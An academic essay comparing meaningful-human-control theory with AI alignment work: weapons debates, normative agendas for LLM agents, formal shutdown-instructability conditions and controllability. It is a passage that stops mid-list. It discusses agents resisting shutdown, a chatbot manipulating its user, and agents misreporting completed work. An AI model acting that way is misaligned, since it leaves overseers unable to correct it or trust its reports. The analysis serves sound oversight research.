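People who disagree about what a term means may still talk to each other. Russell told a UK Parliament committee that Britain applied "autonomous weapon" only to a far more advanced system than other countries had in mind. This let Britain promise never to build one while giving up only weapons that might never exist. British diplomats and their critics still argued with each other in Geneva for years because the talks gave them a reason to.

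Researchers who do not share a forum have no such reason, and they can easily miss work that uses unfamiliar terms. But someone who knew both vocabularies could have translated between them, and Russell knew both. His case suggests that the separation mostly caused the differences in meaning, and that these differences then helped to maintain the separation.

### What Russell took from the weapons debate

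Russell joined the campaign after an email from Human Rights Watch in February 2013. The organisation stressed that robots might kill by mistake, for instance shooting children playing with toy guns, and that they lack compassion. In Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, he recalls replying that he did not really agree with these arguments but supported a ban for another reason.

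His reason was scale. If a person has to find each target, the number of people limits the number of attacks. Without that limit, he argued, an army could release a million small drones, each carrying a few grams of explosive, from one shipping container. *Slaughterbots*, the short film he made in 2017 with money from the Future of Life Institute, shows such drones killing politicians and students. He came to see the campaign's focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake, because it distracted people from weapons that would kill exactly the people their owners intended.

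Russell's argument hardly depends on responsibility gaps. He mentions the "accountability gap" as one of the campaigners' legal objections, and notes the reply that whoever launches the weapon is guilty of either intent or negligence. In his own worst case, a dictator sends a swarm to kill every man in a city, and there is little doubt about who is to blame. The dictator may understand the swarm perfectly, and it does what he wants, so it could satisfy both of the Delft theory's conditions, just as the commander's unlawful weapon does. Even within the weapons debate, then, Russell was not working on the problem that led to the Delft theory.

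Russell's work on alignment starts with the legend of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved. Russell thinks AI researchers repeat Midas's mistake when they give a machine a fixed objective, because people cannot completely specify what they want. He proposes designing machines to be uncertain about people's preferences. Such a machine would ask before doing anything people might dislike, and would let them switch it off.

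Uncertainty could make a machine defer to people. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks a foam order has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the manager and a 30% chance of costing her 10. Placing the order at once is worth 4 on average. If the agent shows her the order first and she stops it only when it is bad, the average rises to 7, so an agent that cares about her interests has a reason to ask. The uncertain AI that Soares and colleagues imagined still resisted correction, but Russell's machine has to treat an objection as evidence about what people want.

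How good that evidence is depends on the manager. If she misjudges one in five good orders and one in five bad ones, asking is worth 5 on average. If she misjudges three in ten of each, asking is worth 4, and the agent gains nothing by it. An agent already certain that the order is good gains nothing from her opinion, and even a small chance that she will cancel by mistake gives it a reason not to ask.

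Research on meaningful human control could have helped here, since much of it is about when a supervisor is attentive and informed enough for her judgment to be worth having. In the interview, Russell did not discuss how to keep the person at the off switch competent. He did worry that people will stop learning and understanding things once machines look after everything, but as a problem for civilisation after AI succeeds rather than as a weakness in the off switch.

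He also trusted software much less when he talked about weapons. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast he said he would be unhappy with a treaty that allowed weapons that a software change could make autonomous. He wanted no physical connection between a weapon's firing circuits and its onboard computer. He wanted a fixed number of weapons for each human control station, so that nobody could build 100 million drones with five stations and claim that people were in control. His alignment proposal, by contrast, depends on how the software reasons, and a company that can write deference into an AI can presumably remove it.

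Russell may have carried so little from one subject to the other because the two approaches suit different threats. A weapons treaty has to restrain governments that may cheat, while his deferential machine is designed for well-meaning makers who cannot say exactly what they want.

The ideas he did carry over were mostly political. On the podcast he suggested that agreeing not to race for autonomous weapons would help countries stop treating AI in general as a race, since a human-level AI would create wealth that everyone could share. In the same episode Javorsky, who led the institute's work on weapons, made the stronger claim that if people cannot agree that AI should not decide to kill, they are unlikely to make the other wise decisions that a good future with AI requires. Both treated governing weapons as practice for governing AI, which linked the two subjects but not their theories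 of control.

### Nyholm's attempt to treat both

Nyholm cites Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in the same article as Russell and Bostrom, which few writers on either side do. He starts with the Tesla Bot, a robot that Elon Musk presented in 2021. Musk promised that it would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. Nyholm connects friendliness with value alignment, and weakness and slowness with what Bostrom calls capability control, meaning limits on what an AI can do.

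He thinks control comes in degrees and has several dimensions. These are whether the thing tracks a person's values, wishes or instructions, whether the person understands it and can monitor it, how easily and precisely she can intervene, and whether she can change or stop it. Control is also more robust if it lasts through a wider range of circumstances, as when a skilled driver keeps control in bad weather.

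This list covers most of what the two literatures discuss. Following a person's wishes is close to both tracking and intent alignment, understanding is part of tracing, and corrigibility protects the ability to change or stop the system. The purchasing manager might be well able to change or stop the system but understand it poorly. Nyholm also notes that different people may hold different shares of control, with no one having much.

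He then uses the list to ask whether control over AI is good in itself. People value self-control but condemn one person's complete control over another. If the AI is an extension of its user, keeping control of it is a kind of self-control, and a firm that keeps its purchasing agent in check shows self-control as an organisation. If a robot looks and behaves like a human being, wanting to control it completely is at least distasteful, because of what it represents. Nyholm therefore recommends building AI that extends human agency and avoiding humanoid robots without a strong reason.

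Treating AI as an extension of its user fits the Delft theory, in which a commander acts through a mechanism that includes the weapon, but it fits the shutdown problem less well. A habit can be hard to break, but unlike an agent resisting shutdown, it does not anticipate the attempt and take precautions. Nyholm mentions the worry that AI may pursue goals beyond people's control, but he does not examine why an agent would resist correction or how to prevent that resistance. He shows that one account of control can accommodate both literatures, but makes little progress on their central problems.

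### Anthropic and the Department of War

Early in 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, involved both subjects. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the department, which wanted to use them without the restrictions Anthropic insisted on against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until a Friday in late February to provide full access.

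Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department would deal only with companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. It had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the restrictions. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter confirming its designation as a supply chain risk, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would challenge the designation in court.

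His case against fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. Without proper oversight, he argued, nobody could count on the weapons to exercise the critical judgment that professional soldiers show every day, and the necessary guardrails did not exist yet. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

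Russell had warned against basing the case against autonomous weapons on accuracy, because accuracy improves with the technology. Amodei's objection would also weaken as the technology improves. He seems to have intended this, since he objected to weapons built with today's systems and not to every weapon that selects its own targets. The Delft theorists do not rule out such weapons either, but their tracing condition requires more than reliability, and Amodei did not say who would be responsible for what the weapon does.

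The dispute could have raised this question clearly. Anthropic knows more than any commander about where Claude fails, but Amodei wrote that operational decisions are for the military to make. Commanders have the authority but may lack the knowledge, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought this division would leave a responsibility gap. Anthropic avoided being the party with knowledge but no authority by refusing to supply Claude for the purpose, but Amodei gave a different reason for refusing.

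Amodei also did not use an argument from alignment, though his company had one. Anthropic asks Claude to accept correction because nobody can yet verify an AI's motives. The same uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before letting such an AI choose whom to kill, however accurate it is. Amodei did not mention Claude's motives or ask whether a weapon running on Claude would stop when told to. A company in a public dispute with a customer may not want to raise doubts about its product's motives.

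Two short statements are weak evidence of what Anthropic's researchers have read, but Amodei's use of the word "judgment" is closer to the wording of the Pentagon's directive than to anything distinctive in either literature.

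## Applying human control theory to language models and agents

Companies began selling agents that run on language models only after Russell gave his interviews and Nyholm wrote about the Tesla Bot. Since then, several writers have applied the Delft theory to these agents and to other uses of generative AI.

There are good reasons to apply human control theory to language models and agents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system respond to people's reasons, and that somebody understand the system and accept that they are answerable for it. They don't require a person to approve each action. A purchasing manager whose agent places sixty orders a day cannot review each one carefully, but she may still be able to meet those two conditions. The theory also covers matters that intent alignment leaves open. An intent-aligned agent tries to do what the manager wants, but intent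 alignment doesn't tell her how to find out whether she expressed her wishes badly, or what she owes the schools that received the chairs it ordered.

The most detailed attempt so far is the September 2026 paper by Baum and colleagues, including the psychologist Markus Langer and Johann Laux, who wrote its legal analysis. They argue that the supervision of agents has lacked the theory's idea of distal reasons. Their account is conceptual, and they did not build or test a system.

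### Why checking every action fails

Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery, divided a supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring the machine, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. A principal who monitors closely also loses the benefit of delegating, so Baum and colleagues want her to put in most of her effort before the agent starts and after it finishes.

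Good managers already treat their staff this way. In Peter Drucker's account, a manager sets goals and limits, leaves the subordinate alone, and judges the result. But the subordinate has learned over the years what the organisation cares about, and the manager can ask her whether she sees why something matters. An AI agent lacks this background, and explaining a point to it in conversation may not change how it behaves afterwards. Baum and colleagues conclude that a principal has to write down the reasons that a human assistant would have learned on the job.

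Baum and colleagues describe a week in which an agent handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but most of those meetings are with students. They give no figures, so the numbers in this table are invented.

| Who asked for a meeting | Requests | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Journalists | 6 | 5 | 1 |
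| Administrative staff | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Students | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose that students usually ask a day or two ahead, when other people have already taken most of the slots. The agent refused nine students, seven because no slot was free and two because an email could settle their questions. Anyone who checked the refusals one at a time would approve all nine. But the agent refused three-quarters of the students and only 5 of the other 28 people, and the head of the group considers supervising students one of her main duties.

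In the Delft theory, a system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change its behaviour. The agent would have accepted the student if a slot had been free, so it tracked the proximal reason. But it would have sent the same nine refusals if the head of the group had not cared about supervision, so it did not track the distal reason.

Checking each action more carefully would not have helped, because none of them was wrong. A monthly summary might not have helped either. It could have included the agent's 35% refusal rate without showing whose requests were refused, and by the time she asked for a breakdown, the students would have gone weeks without supervision.

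Baum and colleagues would welcome software that alerted her when the agent refused more than half the requests from any group. But better software would not be enough by itself, because the alert would depend on a distal reason that someone had already written down. Somebody has to decide beforehand that students are a group worth counting, and nobody would make that decision without knowing that the head of the group has a duty to them.

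### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written statement of these reasons a normative agenda. It sets out the conditions under which the principal keeps delegating, in a form that the agent can follow and that she can later check and revise. It contains four kinds of content, which the examples below illustrate for the research group:

- Purposes tell the agent what to pursue and which purpose takes priority in a conflict. Students' supervision might come before an orderly calendar.
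- Authorisation boundaries rule actions, data and contacts in or out. The agent might be forbidden to forward unpublished manuscripts.
- Considerations are the values and commitments that the agent should weigh when no rule settles a case, such as the group's good relations with its collaborators.
- Escalation triggers tell the agent when to stop and ask. One might apply when it has refused half the students in a week.

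The agenda does not have to be complete. A principal could never list every relevant reason in advance, and Baum and colleagues think much of the content comes with her job. For example, a supervisor owes her students time, and a member of a university has to respect its confidentiality rules, whether or not she writes these duties down.

These inherited duties can conflict, for instance when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. They can also hide choices that the user has to make. A researcher whose own standard of confidentiality is stricter than her university's has to decide which one the agent should follow, and she may not realise this until she sees what it has sent out.

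She also cannot reduce the agenda to fixed rules. Suppose the agent may decline journalists who write without an invitation. If one of them is a long-standing collaborator who also writes for the press, the permission no longer applies. Baum and colleagues think that more detailed wording of the rule could not remove the need for such exceptions, so the agent has to work with reasons that other reasons can defeat. They cite a study by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy moral vignettes but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from noisy ones, which are much more like a professor's inbox.

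Baum and colleagues want to combine three mechanisms that could make an agent follow an agenda. Alignment shapes the agent's dispositions so that it responds to the agenda by itself. Internal containment builds limits into the agent's decision-making, for example with one module that determines which actions are permissible before another chooses the most useful. External containment restricts the agent from outside, with limits on its network access or monitors that hand control back to a person.

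Alignment is thus one way to enforce a standard set by the theory of human control. Many alignment researchers would object to this priority. Containment is meant to work whatever the agent's dispositions are, and Soares and colleagues regarded such restraint as second best. Baum and colleagues could reply that even a perfectly aligned secretary needs to know about the students.

### How the agenda changes

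The principal writes the agenda, the agent acts under it, and the principal then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. Some rounds take a few minutes, such as when the agent asks about a single message, and others follow a change in the principal's job.

Inspection can show the head of the group what she values. She had never written down that students come first, and she realized she believed it only when she saw the nine refusals. Suppose she now tells the agent to hold four slots for students until the day before. If the same 40 requests arrived the next week, the agent would accept seven students instead of three, but it would have to refuse four more of the other people, one of whom might complain. Baum and colleagues want affected people to be able to complain, and they accept that reasonable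 people in the same position could write different agendas.

The software must meet three requirements for this to work. It must represent reasons along with their exceptions, without reducing them to a list of rules. It must keep a record of what the agent did that is short and clear enough for the principal to read and compare with the agenda. It must also apply her revisions to the running agent without full retraining.

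The second requirement depends on accurate records. In the spiral, the principal reviews logs and justifications that the system produced, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Baum and colleagues are aware of this kind of problem and cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues deliberately provoked failures in deployed agents. The study catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting a task as complete when it was not.

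They hold that inspection can still be more than rationalisation after the fact, because the reasons an AI responds to robustly can also faithfully explain its outputs. They defend this claim by citing a work whose title they removed for anonymous review, so readers cannot yet judge the defence. Meanwhile, the head of the group would do well to rely on evidence that the agent did not write. Her calendar and the senders' emails show which students got a meeting, though not why the agent refused the others.

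Baum and colleagues think that present agents probably do not meet these requirements in any demanding sense. If so, they say, people should put off using agents for high-risk work rather than lower the standard. So even if the Delft theory is right about what agents need, people may not yet be able to build it.

### Whose reasons the agent tracks

The argument so far assumes that the agent tracks one particular person's reasons. Herman Veluwenkamp raised a difficulty for that assumption in 2022. He began by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which actually count for or against an action. For example, the head of the group may be motivated by a wish for a quiet week, but her students' need for supervision is a normative reason whether or not it moves her.

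Veluwenkamp argued that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons. The Delft theory starts from Fischer and Ravizza's account, on which an addict has a motivating reason for what he does but is not in control, because he cannot respond to the reasons for stopping. Baum and colleagues agree, because most of what belongs in an agenda binds the principal however she feels about it.

But many ethicists think that normative reasons are the same for everyone. According to classical utilitarianism, if a meeting would increase happiness, that is as much a reason for the agent's developer as for the head of the group. If an agent responds perfectly to such reasons and somebody is still harmed, we cannot find out who was in control by asking whose reasons the agent tracked, because they were everybody's. Defenders of the Delft theory had expected the tracking condition to help answer this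 question.

Veluwenkamp considered three responses to this problem. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are the same for everyone, but they would then have to reject many moral theories. They could let systems track motivating reasons, but they would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. Or they could stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility and rely on the tracing condition instead. He found this last option the most plausible.

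Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to the principal because of her social roles. The duty of confidentiality may rest on reasons that apply to everyone, but it enters this agenda as a duty she has as a member of her university. She owes these students supervision because she is their supervisor. The agent therefore tracks her reasons rather than reasons in general. Baum and colleagues accept that this restricts their account to cases where a principal has a definite role.

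The reply works well for supervision, since a developer or a passing stranger has no duty to supervise these students. It works less well for confidentiality, because the technician who installed the agent belongs to the same university and has the same duty. Two professors who supervise a student together and share an agent would be even harder to tell apart. If one of them wrote the agenda and agreed to keep it up to date, that would single her out, but more because of what she understood and accepted than because of whose reasons the agent tracked. That brings Baum and colleagues closer to Veluwenkamp's own solution than their reply suggests.

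### Who answers when the agent does harm

People often design a system of oversight first and ask afterwards who is responsible when it fails, which Baum and colleagues think is one way responsibility gaps arise. On their view, a principal fulfils her duty to guard against harm by writing and maintaining the agenda, much as a driver fulfils hers by taking care to avoid collisions. After a harm, they ask whether the agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected the results as often as the risk demanded. They see little sense in asking whether she foresaw the particular message that caused the harm, since she gave up that kind of foresight when she delegated.

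The head of the group then owes an answer. The paper relies on an account of "strict moral answerability" that one of its authors, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, published in 2024. A person who is answerable for a harm owes the people affected an explanation of her reasons, but she does not necessarily deserve blame. If a student asks why nobody had time to see him, the head of the group might justify the refusals by pointing to more urgent commitments, or admit that the agenda was faulty and explain why she could not reasonably have known. If she can do neither, he may be right to blame her. He is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his request.

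The word "strict" comes from criminal law, where some offences require neither intention nor negligence. The strictness matters most when the principal did everything right and the agent still leaks a manuscript in a way nobody could have expected. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. Nobody can respond to the danger of an unforeseeable leak, so on his view nobody has to answer for this one. Kiener replies that a person also has an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. The head of the group had this opportunity each time she revised the agenda.

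Kiener's account closes one part of the responsibility gap. The maker of Matthias's elevator would owe an explanation for the wait even if nobody could have predicted it. But Sparrow asked whom a court should try for the killing of surrendered soldiers, and a court should not try a careful commander who owes an explanation but deserves no blame. Baum and colleagues also leave aside who should pay compensation. Someone who thinks victims are owed more than an explanation will conclude that the gap is smaller but still there.

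Other harms do involve a fault, and Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It never mentions students | The principal |
| Translation | The software does not turn the agenda into something the agent can use | It reduces "protect supervision" to a search for the word "supervision" | The provider of the agent |
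| Compliance | The running agent does not follow the agenda | It forwards a manuscript despite the ban | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda | She skips her weekly review, or the logs are unreadable | The principal, or the provider if the logs are at fault |

More than one party may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that a larger share of responsibility for one person need not leave less for another. They expect cases where several people are responsible to be common, and consider an excess of responsibility easier to manage than a gap. The principal and the provider can therefore each be fully answerable, though in practice each may wait for the other to respond.

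Alignment researchers would want to separate two kinds of compliance failure. An agent may forward an unpublished manuscript because it did not recognise that the attachment was unpublished, or it may recognise this and send the manuscript anyway to finish the task. The provider is accountable in both cases, but better recognition of attachments would prevent only the first.

The theory also has a narrow scope. Baum and colleagues set aside cases where there are several principals, where agents negotiate with each other, or where the principal is an institution. That excludes much commercial use. The purchasing agent at the chair firm falls within their account only if its principal is the manager rather than the firm.

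Even a single principal needs time to read and revise, and Baum and colleagues expect the arrangement to fail if her employer does not give her that time. They also worry about "oversight theatre", in which people produce agendas and inspection records to satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does. Their requirements make this easier to recognise but cannot prevent it.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

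Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Lawmakers mostly had in mind systems with identifiable moments when someone can step in. Baum and colleagues argue that oversight through an agenda can also satisfy the article, and match their requirements to its wording.

The people in charge of a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Baum and colleagues think that, for an agent, unexpected performance can mean a pattern across many actions, such as the nine refusals. An overseer must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, which is easier if the agenda states reasons. She must be able to override the system or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Revisions to the agenda and limits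 imposed from outside the agent would help her do this. It can be hard to say what counts as a safe state, as Soares and colleagues found with their half-finished building.

The comparison leaves out one point on the article's list, that overseers should stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on what a machine tells them. The omission seems significant because a principal who reads an agent's account of its own week is at risk of trusting it too much. A written agenda can help only if she compares the account with it.

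The Act also divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Providers must build systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. Baum and colleagues suggest that writing an agenda could count as part of the deployer's duty. But under Article 25, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on a provider's obligations. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could amount to such a modification.

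They have shown at most that an agenda is compatible with Article 14. The article requires oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so an agent that fails their standard may still be legal. The article also applies only to high-risk systems. A program that ranks job applicants would normally count as one, but an agent that answers a professor's email normally would not.

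### Creative work, science and philosophy

An agenda assumes that the principal already has reasons, even if she discovers some of them late. But a painter or songwriter often does not know what she wants until she sees a version she dislikes. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) takes up this problem for people who make images, music or text with generative AI, and asks when the result is still theirs.

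Suppose a user asks a system for a picture of a cat in boots and gets one. The system's default style may have determined almost everything else about the picture, and the user can generate it again fifty times without her own judgment shaping it. If the system also learns from what she accepts, it may keep offering her what she liked before, so that she never has occasion to want something new. Cao cites Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues' *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (2025) to support the point that a system can predict someone's past preferences without making her better able to understand the system or intervene.

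Cao therefore rewrites the tracking condition. A creator's reasons must be able to form and change while she works, and she must be able to consider each change and accept or reject it. The changes must then affect how the work develops, and she must be able to take the work in a direction the system did not offer. These conditions have the advantage of ruling out reasons invented afterwards. If a songwriter says she always wanted a sparse arrangement but turned down every sparse version, that reason did not control the song.

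This version of tracking also reveals a weakness in the ordinary one. If an agent gradually persuades the purchasing manager that price is all that matters, and then buys the cheapest foam, its behaviour matches her reasons. The agenda that Baum and colleagues describe might not reveal the problem, because she would have revised it herself. Cao would ask whether she ever had a real chance to examine and reject the change, which is a better question but much harder to answer from outside.

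Cao adapts fourteen questions that investors ask company founders so that creators can use them to examine themselves. For example, "Can you pivot?" becomes a question about whether the creator can think of a direction the AI did not suggest. Cao does not treat the answers as proof of authorship, since an articulate person may explain choices she never really made, and says the framework has not yet been empirically validated.

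*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to research that relies on machine learning, and notes that the systems scientists work with are less sharply identifiable than a drone or a tank. The same is true of many agents. The professor's secretary consists of a language model, a calendar, an email account and her instructions, and different companies may run the model, the calendar and the email account. Someone has to decide how much of this counts as the system before anyone can ask whether a person understands it.

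*Human-controllable AI* more simply recommends matching the degree of human control to the risk of the task. An AI could handle data entry or basic customer support on its own. It could propose content moderation decisions under human supervision, and a person would always make the final decision about surgery or the use of weapons. A firm could apply this much more easily than a normative agenda. But declining a meeting would presumably count as a routine task, so the agent would be free to turn away most of the students. The harm in that example accumulated over many decisions that were each nearly harmless, so a scheme that grades tasks one by one is likely to miss it.

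Among these applications, Loi's (2026) paper on philosophers who write with AI, in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, comes closest to a trial with real models. Loi uses the tracing condition to ask whether the philosopher understood what the models produced and endorses it as her own work. Readers cannot tell this from the finished text, because a model can produce all the usual signs of careful thought. So Loi proposes that authors publish a record of how they worked, detailed enough for others to see where their judgment made a difference and whether they understood the result.

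Loi tried this on the article itself, which several Claude models and GPT-5 Thinking helped to write. The models drafted passages, and Loi accepted, changed or overrode them. The published record includes logs of each substantive revision, with the earlier text, the new text and the reason for the change. The models also drafted these records under Loi's direction, and the original conversations are available only on request.

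The trial exposed a problem with the tracing condition. Loi admits approving some passages without the expertise to defend them, including a reading of Sartre that a specialist might dispute. Scholars also rely on co-authors for passages they could not defend themselves, but a human co-author can answer for her part. If approval without full understanding satisfies the tracing condition, a manager who trusts her agent's reading of a fire standard may satisfy it too. Loi leaves open how much understanding is enough. The trial was also a single case, and nobody independent has assessed it.

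The record shows what a person did with several models, but not whether the models' behaviour depended on that person's reasons, which is what tracking requires. Neither Baum and colleagues nor Cao tested this. An experimenter could start by running the secretary agent many times on the same 40 requests, half the time with a sentence in the agenda about the importance of supervising students and half without, and counting how many students it turned away. She would also need to include cases the sentence does not mention, such as a student asking for a reference letter, to find out whether the agent was acting on the commitment or only on the instruction about meetings.

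## Work on human control from within alignment research

Cao, Loi, and Baum and colleagues adapted the Delft theory to machines its founders did not have in mind. Some alignment researchers instead came to human control by asking who should decide what an AI pursues, or how anyone could enforce a decision on an AI that is already running.

### What an AI should be aligned with

People who agree that an AI should be aligned may still disagree about what it should be aligned with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. The table applies them to the chair firm's purchasing agent, supposing that the manager has told it to find the cheapest foam.

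| Target | What the agent buys | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The cheapest foam of any kind | It may follow her words too literally |
| Expressed intentions | The cheapest foam that works in a chair, which is what she meant | She may intend something harmful or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | Whatever her past orders suggest she likes | People choose things that harm them, and get used to having too little |
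| Informed preferences | What she would choose if she were rational and had read the data sheet | A well-informed person can still want to harm others |
| Interests | Whatever is best for her | An act can be in her interest and still be wrong, as stealing may be |
| Values | What the agent morally ought to buy, by the standards of a person or a society | People disagree about values, and someone has to choose |

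Gabriel preferred the last option because moral principles can combine the others. For instance, a principle might let the manager direct the agent as she likes unless the result would harm someone else, so she could insist on the lowest price but not on foam that fails the fire standard.

The tracking condition leaves a similar choice open, since it requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons without specifying which ones are relevant. Veluwenkamp distinguished the reasons that move a person from the reasons that really count, and argued that tracking has to concern the reasons that really count. An agent that follows the manager's instructions, intentions or past choices responds to what moves her. Her interests and values are closer to the reasons that really count. Informed preferences are a borderline case, because some philosophers think such reasons are simply what someone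 would want if she were rational and informed.

Gabriel also doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and add the values later. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn the highest score it can, which suits moral theories that add up benefits. It is less clear how to make such an agent respect a right, which forbids some acts however much others would gain. Suppose training deducts 100 points for buying illegal foam and awards one point for each euro saved. The agent will then break the fire standard whenever doing so saves more than 100 euros.

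Developers also cannot avoid the moral question by having an AI learn from what people do, because somebody has to decide whose behaviour it learns from, and people can be wrong about what is right. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to use in practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use when they choose, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about choices they have actually made.

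Gabriel mostly discussed the six targets with one person and one agent in mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider the goals and well-being of people other than the user. In the foam example, those people would include the schoolchildren, who never dealt with the agent.

### A formal definition of control

Developers may give an AI agent a bad goal, or the agent may fail to achieve a good one, so somebody needs to be able to stop it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) tried to define precisely what that requires. They considered only the instruction to shut down, because they thought that solving this case was probably the key to the general problem.

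Let *H* = 0 mean that the person asks for a shutdown, and *S* = 0 that the system shuts down, along with any agents it has created. *U* is the value of the outcome to her, with 0 as a neutral level, and *k* is the information she has. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If she asks for a shutdown, it is certain to happen. The "do" extends this to requests that she would not normally make.
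- Vigilance: if E[*U* | *k*] < E[*U* under shutdown | *k*], then *H* = 0. She asks for a shutdown whenever, given her information, stopping is better than going on. The agent must behave in a way that makes sure of this, so it cannot deceive her to avoid being stopped.
- Caution: E[*U* under shutdown] ≥ 0. On average, shutting down does not leave her below the neutral level.

The third condition, caution, closes a loophole. Suppose the purchasing agent makes itself the only one able to pay the suppliers. Letting it continue costs the firm 5, but stopping it halts the factory and costs 20. A vigilant manager would let it continue, so the agent would never have to disobey her. The agent still fails the test of caution, because a shutdown is worth −20.

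Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown instructable agent does no harm on average. The person asks for a shutdown whenever stopping is better than continuing, and the agent complies, so the result is no worse than a shutdown. Caution ensures that a shutdown has a value of at least 0.

The guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 99 of every 100 orders are worth 1 to the manager, the other is for dangerous foam and is worth −50 to her, and she sees none of them. The average order is worth 0.49, so she is right not to stop the agent and counts as vigilant. If the agent would also stop when told to, and stopping it causes no loss, it meets all three conditions even though the chairs still go to the schools.

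### Obeying a person and serving her

An agent could also shut down at the right times without obeying anyone. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment, and show how it differs from control with a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she would prefer, and then does the opposite of what she said. The bot is shutdown aligned because it stops exactly when stopping is better for her. But if all she wants is for the bot to obey her, it leaves her worse off than one that simply shuts down.

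They test whether she is in control by asking whether the agent would still serve her if she changed her mind. They proved that an agent passes this test for every change of mind that leaves her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. The test resembles the tracking condition, which also depends on how a system would behave if a person's reasons were different.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same machine. On the Delft theory, a car that stops a tired driver from pulling out in front of a cyclist may be under more meaningful human control than one that obeys him. If the driver only wants the car to do as he says, it obstructs him under Carey and Everitt's test. They accept that designers must sometimes limit a user's control to prevent harmful requests, but they treat this as a reduction in control, whereas the Delft theorists can describe it as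 control by other people.

Carey and Everitt then examined methods for building such an agent. One of them, causal indifference, improves on the utility indifference that Soares and colleagues analysed. The agent scores each plan by adding how well it would do if someone pressed the shutdown button to how well it would do if nobody did, and ignores any effect of the plan on the chance of a press. The purchasing agent now has a reason to make its helper program obey the stop command, because a runaway helper lowers the plan's score in the case where someone presses the button. But the agent still has no reason to tell the manager what she needs to know to press the button at the right time.

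Carey and Everitt's own method has the agent do its task as well as it can while meeting the three conditions. The method works by definition, but the conditions refer to what is really good for the person, and developers who could specify that could simply tell the agent to pursue it. Carey and Everitt acknowledged this problem and suggested partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan and training agents to prefer actions that people can reverse.

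### Why Li, Feng and Sun want more than alignment

Carey and Everitt proved theorems about idealised agents, whereas Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, consider agents that companies can already deploy. They argue that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for safety, because training gives a model a tendency to behave well, including to obey a stop order, but not a mechanism that makes it stop. They define controllability as an agent's ability to yield reliably when someone with authority stops, overrides, redirects or restricts it while it is running, and to remain useful when nobody does.

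Li and colleagues argue that controllability matters precisely when alignment is imperfect or uncertain, in reply to the objection that a better-aligned model would defer to people voluntarily. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. It holds that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, and that sufficient safety measures might control an unaligned one, though it is disputed whether they could control very capable systems.

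Much of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Li and colleagues use the word for models as companies train them now, while the other paper uses it for a perfect case. Carey and Everitt's chatbot example suggests that even the perfect case needs a qualification, since an agent can serve someone's interests and still disobey her. Perfect alignment guarantees control only if the developer wants to be obeyed. It may also leave users with less control, because a model trained to its developer's standards can refuse users' requests.

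Li and colleagues list five properties that a controllable system needs:

- Authority: when a higher-ranking order conflicts with the task, the order wins.
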